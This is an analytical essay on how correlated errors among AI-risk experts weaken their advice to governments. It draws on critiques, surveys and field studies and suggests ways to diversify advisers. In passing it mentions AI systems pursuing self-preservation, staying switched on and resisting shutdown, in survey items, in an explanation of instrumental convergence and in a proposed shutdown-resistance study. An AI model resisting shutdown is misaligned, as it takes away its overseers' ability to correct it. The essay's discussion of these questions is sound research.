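If each expert is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of 20 independent experts would be off by about 2.2 points. With a correlation of 0.3 between experts' errors (r), the average would be off by 5.8 points, and expanding the group to 100 would only reduce that to 5.5. Halving r would make the original 20 experts equivalent to 5.2 independent ones, up from about 3. The government would therefore do better to find people who think differently than to invite another 80 who think alike.

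The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the government takes a plain average. It also assumes that the experts' estimates centre on the truth. If a field mainly attracts people who worry easily, their average estimate of the risk will be too high however many of them the government asks.

The correlation r is between the experts' errors, not their answers, so twenty experts who agree because they are all right have made no shared mistake. Measuring r requires many questions with known answers, and nobody has these for human extinction, so the value of 0.3 for r is only an illustration.

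Asking a second group helps most when its errors are unrelated to the first group's. If errors within a circle have a correlation (r) of 0.3, 40 experts from one circle count as about 3.1 independent experts, while 20 from each of two unrelated circles count as 6.0. This works only if the second circle knows roughly as much as the first. If its members' errors were more than about 1.7 times as large, giving both circles equal weight would be worse than asking the first 20 alone.

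Experts are especially likely to make the same error when they all rely on one argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but the theory behind it has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the chance of disaster would then also be one in 1,000, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Twenty physicists checking the calculation might catch an arithmetic error but all accept the same faulty theory.

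### Contested values and a narrow community

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the best-known critique of existential risk research from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field's most influential works share a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human. Total utilitarians aim for the greatest possible sum of well-being across everyone who will ever live. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future.

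Few people hold all three views. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are only some of those consequentialists. *From Paperclips to Bombs* puts the share who favour consequentialism at 63.9% among members of LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long debated AI risk. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, but the gap is large.

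Cremer and Kemp say these values enter the research through the definition of existential risk. In 2013 Bostrom classed a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would count as a catastrophe, although many people would call it a success.

The definition affects which policies look acceptable. If giving up advanced technology counts as a catastrophe, banning a dangerous technology can look as bad as building it. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats AI as the largest source of existential risk this century, but recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp also worry about emergency powers. They cite an essay in which Bostrom considers making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones,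 so that the authorities could stop anyone about to use a devastating new technology. A government could adopt such a system in the name of survival and keep it for other purposes.

They also complain about who does the research. Most of it took place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors paid for much of it. They cite Hong and Page, who used theory and simulations to argue that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. The formula for correlated errors supports this, as long as the newcomers are not much less accurate than the existing experts.

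The argument about definitions is the strongest part of the critique, but it applies mainly to the half of the definition that concerns humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different values would want to avoid extinction, and someone can fear that AI will kill everyone alive without having any view about transhumanism. They also acknowledge that a rare moral view can be correct. People in this circle sometimes reach different policy conclusions too. MIRI's leaders, for example, came to think that AI development had to slow down.

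In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), Sundaram, Maas and Beard examined their own field more gently. They drew on its literature and their own experience to ask, among other things, how scholars should choose which risks to put first, what harm the field might do, and how diverse it is. They offered possible answers without settling on any. This method can identify disagreements that insiders consider important, but it can't measure how common each view is, and insiders may overlook an assumption they all share.

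### How a community passes on its assumptions

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied, as outsiders, how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. They analysed its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

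They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, follows debates about AI on online forums and decides to work on its risks. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At each step she meets people who share the assumptions she started with. A popular but wrong forecast could influence her choice of career, the research she reads and the work that wins prizes, and these could then seem to confirm it.

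The study gives a plausible account of how errors could become correlated but doesn't show how strongly correlated they are. Nearly every academic field has reading groups, career advice and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or economics.

Ahmed has also described people on the edge of the community who don't fit the pattern. In a podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said some computer science professors had used money from the FTX Future Fund to take a semester off teaching and thought of the money as an ordinary grant. Others told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

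How the study was published raises the same problem of like-minded judges. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that she belonged to a group that might be called "AI ethics". She had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher, and their authors reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the computing community, which is a fair reason to look for different reviewers. But in any community, reviewers who share an author's outlook are likely to miss the same mistakes the author did.

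### Criticism from inside, small beginnings and shared assumptions

People in the field reply that they publish criticism of themselves. Cremer and Kemp held posts at two of its main centres when they wrote their paper, and two of the three people who wrote *Probing the Improbable* worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers who signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* conceded that the field needed a wider variety of methods and perspectives, and promised to work towards it.

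Cremer gave a less flattering account in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. She said some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She didn't know whether their fear was justified. Several grantmakers replied publicly that it wasn't. One said the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made, and another said whoever had warned them didn't speak for Open Philanthropy.

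These answers are good evidence that at least some funders tolerated criticism. But a junior researcher who expects to lose a grant may stay silent even if no funder would retaliate. Cremer's account is one side of a private dispute, however, and some of the resistance may have been to the paper itself. One commenter thought it covered too much, asserted points instead of arguing for them, and ignored the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The same commenter argued that funders may stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. That is reasonable in principle, but a funder is a poor judge of arguments about its own assumptions.

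Another reply is that every field starts small. In 2005 hardly anyone else wanted to study human extinction, so the first researchers had few possible colleagues. This explains how the problem arose, but it doesn't make the early experts' errors less correlated. It is also a weaker excuse for AI safety today, since most of the field's conference papers now come from outside the dedicated organisations. The researchers outside those organisations may have reduced the correlation, although many work on problems that the older community defined.

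Shared assumptions also have a benefit. Researchers who agree on what "reward hacking" means can compare results and build on each other's experiments without arguing about first principles in every paper. Physicists and economists also rely on shared assumptions. How much harm these assumptions do depends on whether outsiders check the work, and AI safety may not get enough of that checking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field lost some of academia's strengths, along with its drawbacks, by building its own intellectual world outside academia.

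In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of such checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie did all the coding himself and was proposing a code of practice that would require these checks. The measure also puts new papers at a disadvantage, because they can hardly cite replications that nobody has had time to do. Counting the later studies that tried to repeat each result would be fairer. Nine of the ten papers did seriously discuss their own limitations or remaining risks.

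### What other AI researchers think

If concern about AI catastrophe came only from a small circle, we would expect most researchers outside it to dismiss the idea. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). But the list comes from a campaign group, and people with striking opinions are the most likely to appear on such a list.

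Surveys reach more ordinary researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

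| Statement | Agree, all respondents | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
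| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Most respondents outside AI safety took catastrophic risk seriously as a subject for research. They differed from the safety researchers mainly over how large the risk is and whether people could simply switch off a dangerous system. Respondents from industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

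The safety researchers' averages are weak evidence about their field. All nine averages that Field reports for them, including the six in the table, match a whole number divided by seven, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their errors are therefore likely to be correlated.

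The low response rate is a problem for the whole sample. About 85 people agreed that technical researchers should be concerned. If the 980 or so people on the mailing list who didn't respond had all disagreed, the true share would be 8%, and if they had all agreed, it would be 98%. Neither is likely, but the survey alone can't show where the true share falls between them. The answers also date from before February 2025, and opinions about how far away AGI is may have changed a great deal since.

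A much larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, reached thousands of mainstream researchers. According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%, a risk that engineers would not accept in a bridge. These surveys suggest that specialists are much more worried than their colleagues, but they don't support the idea that only a small circle is worried. They also don't show which group is closer to the truth.

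### Choosing the subject and knowing the arguments

People who worry about AI risk have more reason than others to specialise in it. Suppose 1,000 students guess the chance of an AI catastrophe, 50 of them put it above one half, and those 50 become the field's safety researchers. If they were surveyed later, all of them would still put the chance above one half, even if they had learned nothing since. They would agree only because of who entered the field.

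Researchers outside the field may be wrong for a different reason, which is that they may not know its main arguments. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. For "scalable oversight", methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) A low estimate of the risk deserves less weight when it comes from someone who has never encountered the main arguments for a high one.

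Field suggests that some scepticism comes from this unfamiliarity. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the general link was weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People in any large field are also unfamiliar with some of its terms. In the same survey, 41% of respondents knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

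The direction of cause is also unclear, because someone who is already worried will read more about safety. Field's survey included a small experiment in which participants gave their opinions before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random: three warnings about technology and one neutral news article. Concern rose slightly, but the differences could have been due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text.

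A longer version would be a better test. Organisers could recruit machine-learning researchers who have never worked on safety and pay a random half of them to spend two weeks on the best arguments from both sides. If their estimates moved most of the way towards the specialists', unfamiliarity with the arguments would explain much of the gap, though the arguments that persuaded them could still be wrong. If their estimates barely moved, the gap would have more to do with which people become specialists.

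### How expert opinion reaches governments

Researchers on existential risk have had more access to governments than their numbers would suggest. Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks and that Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, referred to Ord. Staff from the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council supported a later review by two Cambridge researchers, Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. GovAI places some of its researchers in government departments. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, but gave no source for the figure.

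Advice can seem to come from more people than it does. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI in *The Precipice* drew on a survey of machine-learning researchers, though Cremer and Kemp doubt that such a survey can show whether AI is an existential risk. Ord then co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report for British policymakers that echoed the book's recommendations on AI. The errors in the survey, the book and the report would be highly correlated, so the effective number of sources would be close to one, even though an official who had read them all might think that three sources agreed.

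The choice of advisers also matters because experts are asked to judge how much risk is acceptable, as well as to supply facts. Before physicists ran new particle colliders, officials had to decide what chance of destroying the Earth would be small enough to accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that officials left this to the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratories consulted. A physicist can calculate the chance that a collision will produce something dangerous, but has no special authority to say how much danger everyone else should accept. Nor does an AI researcher who is asked whether a 1% risk of catastrophe would be worth the benefits.

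The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on a much wider group. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. About 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. This makes it hard for any one institute or donor to control who the advisers are. The advisers may still make the same mistakes, since nominees from different countries may have studied in the same few departments and read the same papers. Governments may also prefer people who agree with their policies.

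The report describes disagreements among experts but makes no policy recommendations, leaving governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. But prose is a poor way to convey how divided a group is, because "experts disagree" could mean a split of 50 to 50 or 95 to five. If contributors gave private estimates before drafting began, the report could print the spread of answers next to the text. Readers could then see how much of the final agreement existed from the start and how much came from drafting the report together.

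### Ways to get more independent advice

Collecting private answers first is also the basis of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it with 272 experts from around the world. Revision lets people correct mistakes, but it also makes their answers less independent, because everyone has seen the same summary. An official should therefore look at the first round as well as the last, since agreement in the first round is stronger evidence than agreement that appears only after revision.

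Open calls for advisers or grant applicants bring in people the organisers would not have thought of, but they do little good if the organisers then choose those who share their views. MATS scores applicants on how they rank AI risks, which could have this effect. A funder could reserve some places for qualified applicants who reject the usual ranking, and let reviewers from another field choose among them.

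In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. This would suit the question of whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, on which Field's groups were far apart. The two sides could choose the models, write the instructions, and decide in advance how often a model would have to resist shutdown for the sceptics to change their minds. The method is much less useful for estimating the chance of human extinction, because no result would settle that question in time. It also can't reveal an assumption that both sides share.

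Jehn and colleagues found that American and British authors dominate existential risk research. Regional centres could help correct this, but how much would depend on who staffed and funded them. Suppose a panel has ten advisers from existing centres and ten from a new one, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation between the groups were also 0.3, the 20 advisers would count as 3.0 independent judgements. If it were 0.1, they would count as 4.3. But if the new centre hired mostly people trained at the old ones and relied on the same donor, the correlation between the groups might be 0.25, and the 20 would count as only 3.2. Local universities and governments would therefore have to pay for such a centre and choose its staff, which few have yet shown an interest in doing.

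Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies on existential risk. Assemblies are better suited to questions of value, such as how much freedom to give up for safety, than to technical ones. One critic of their paper pointed out that an assembly can't easily represent people who are not yet born. Its members would also have to learn about AI from experts chosen for them. If all those experts came from one circle, the citizens would inherit its errors, so the organisers would need to let critics of the field pick some of them.
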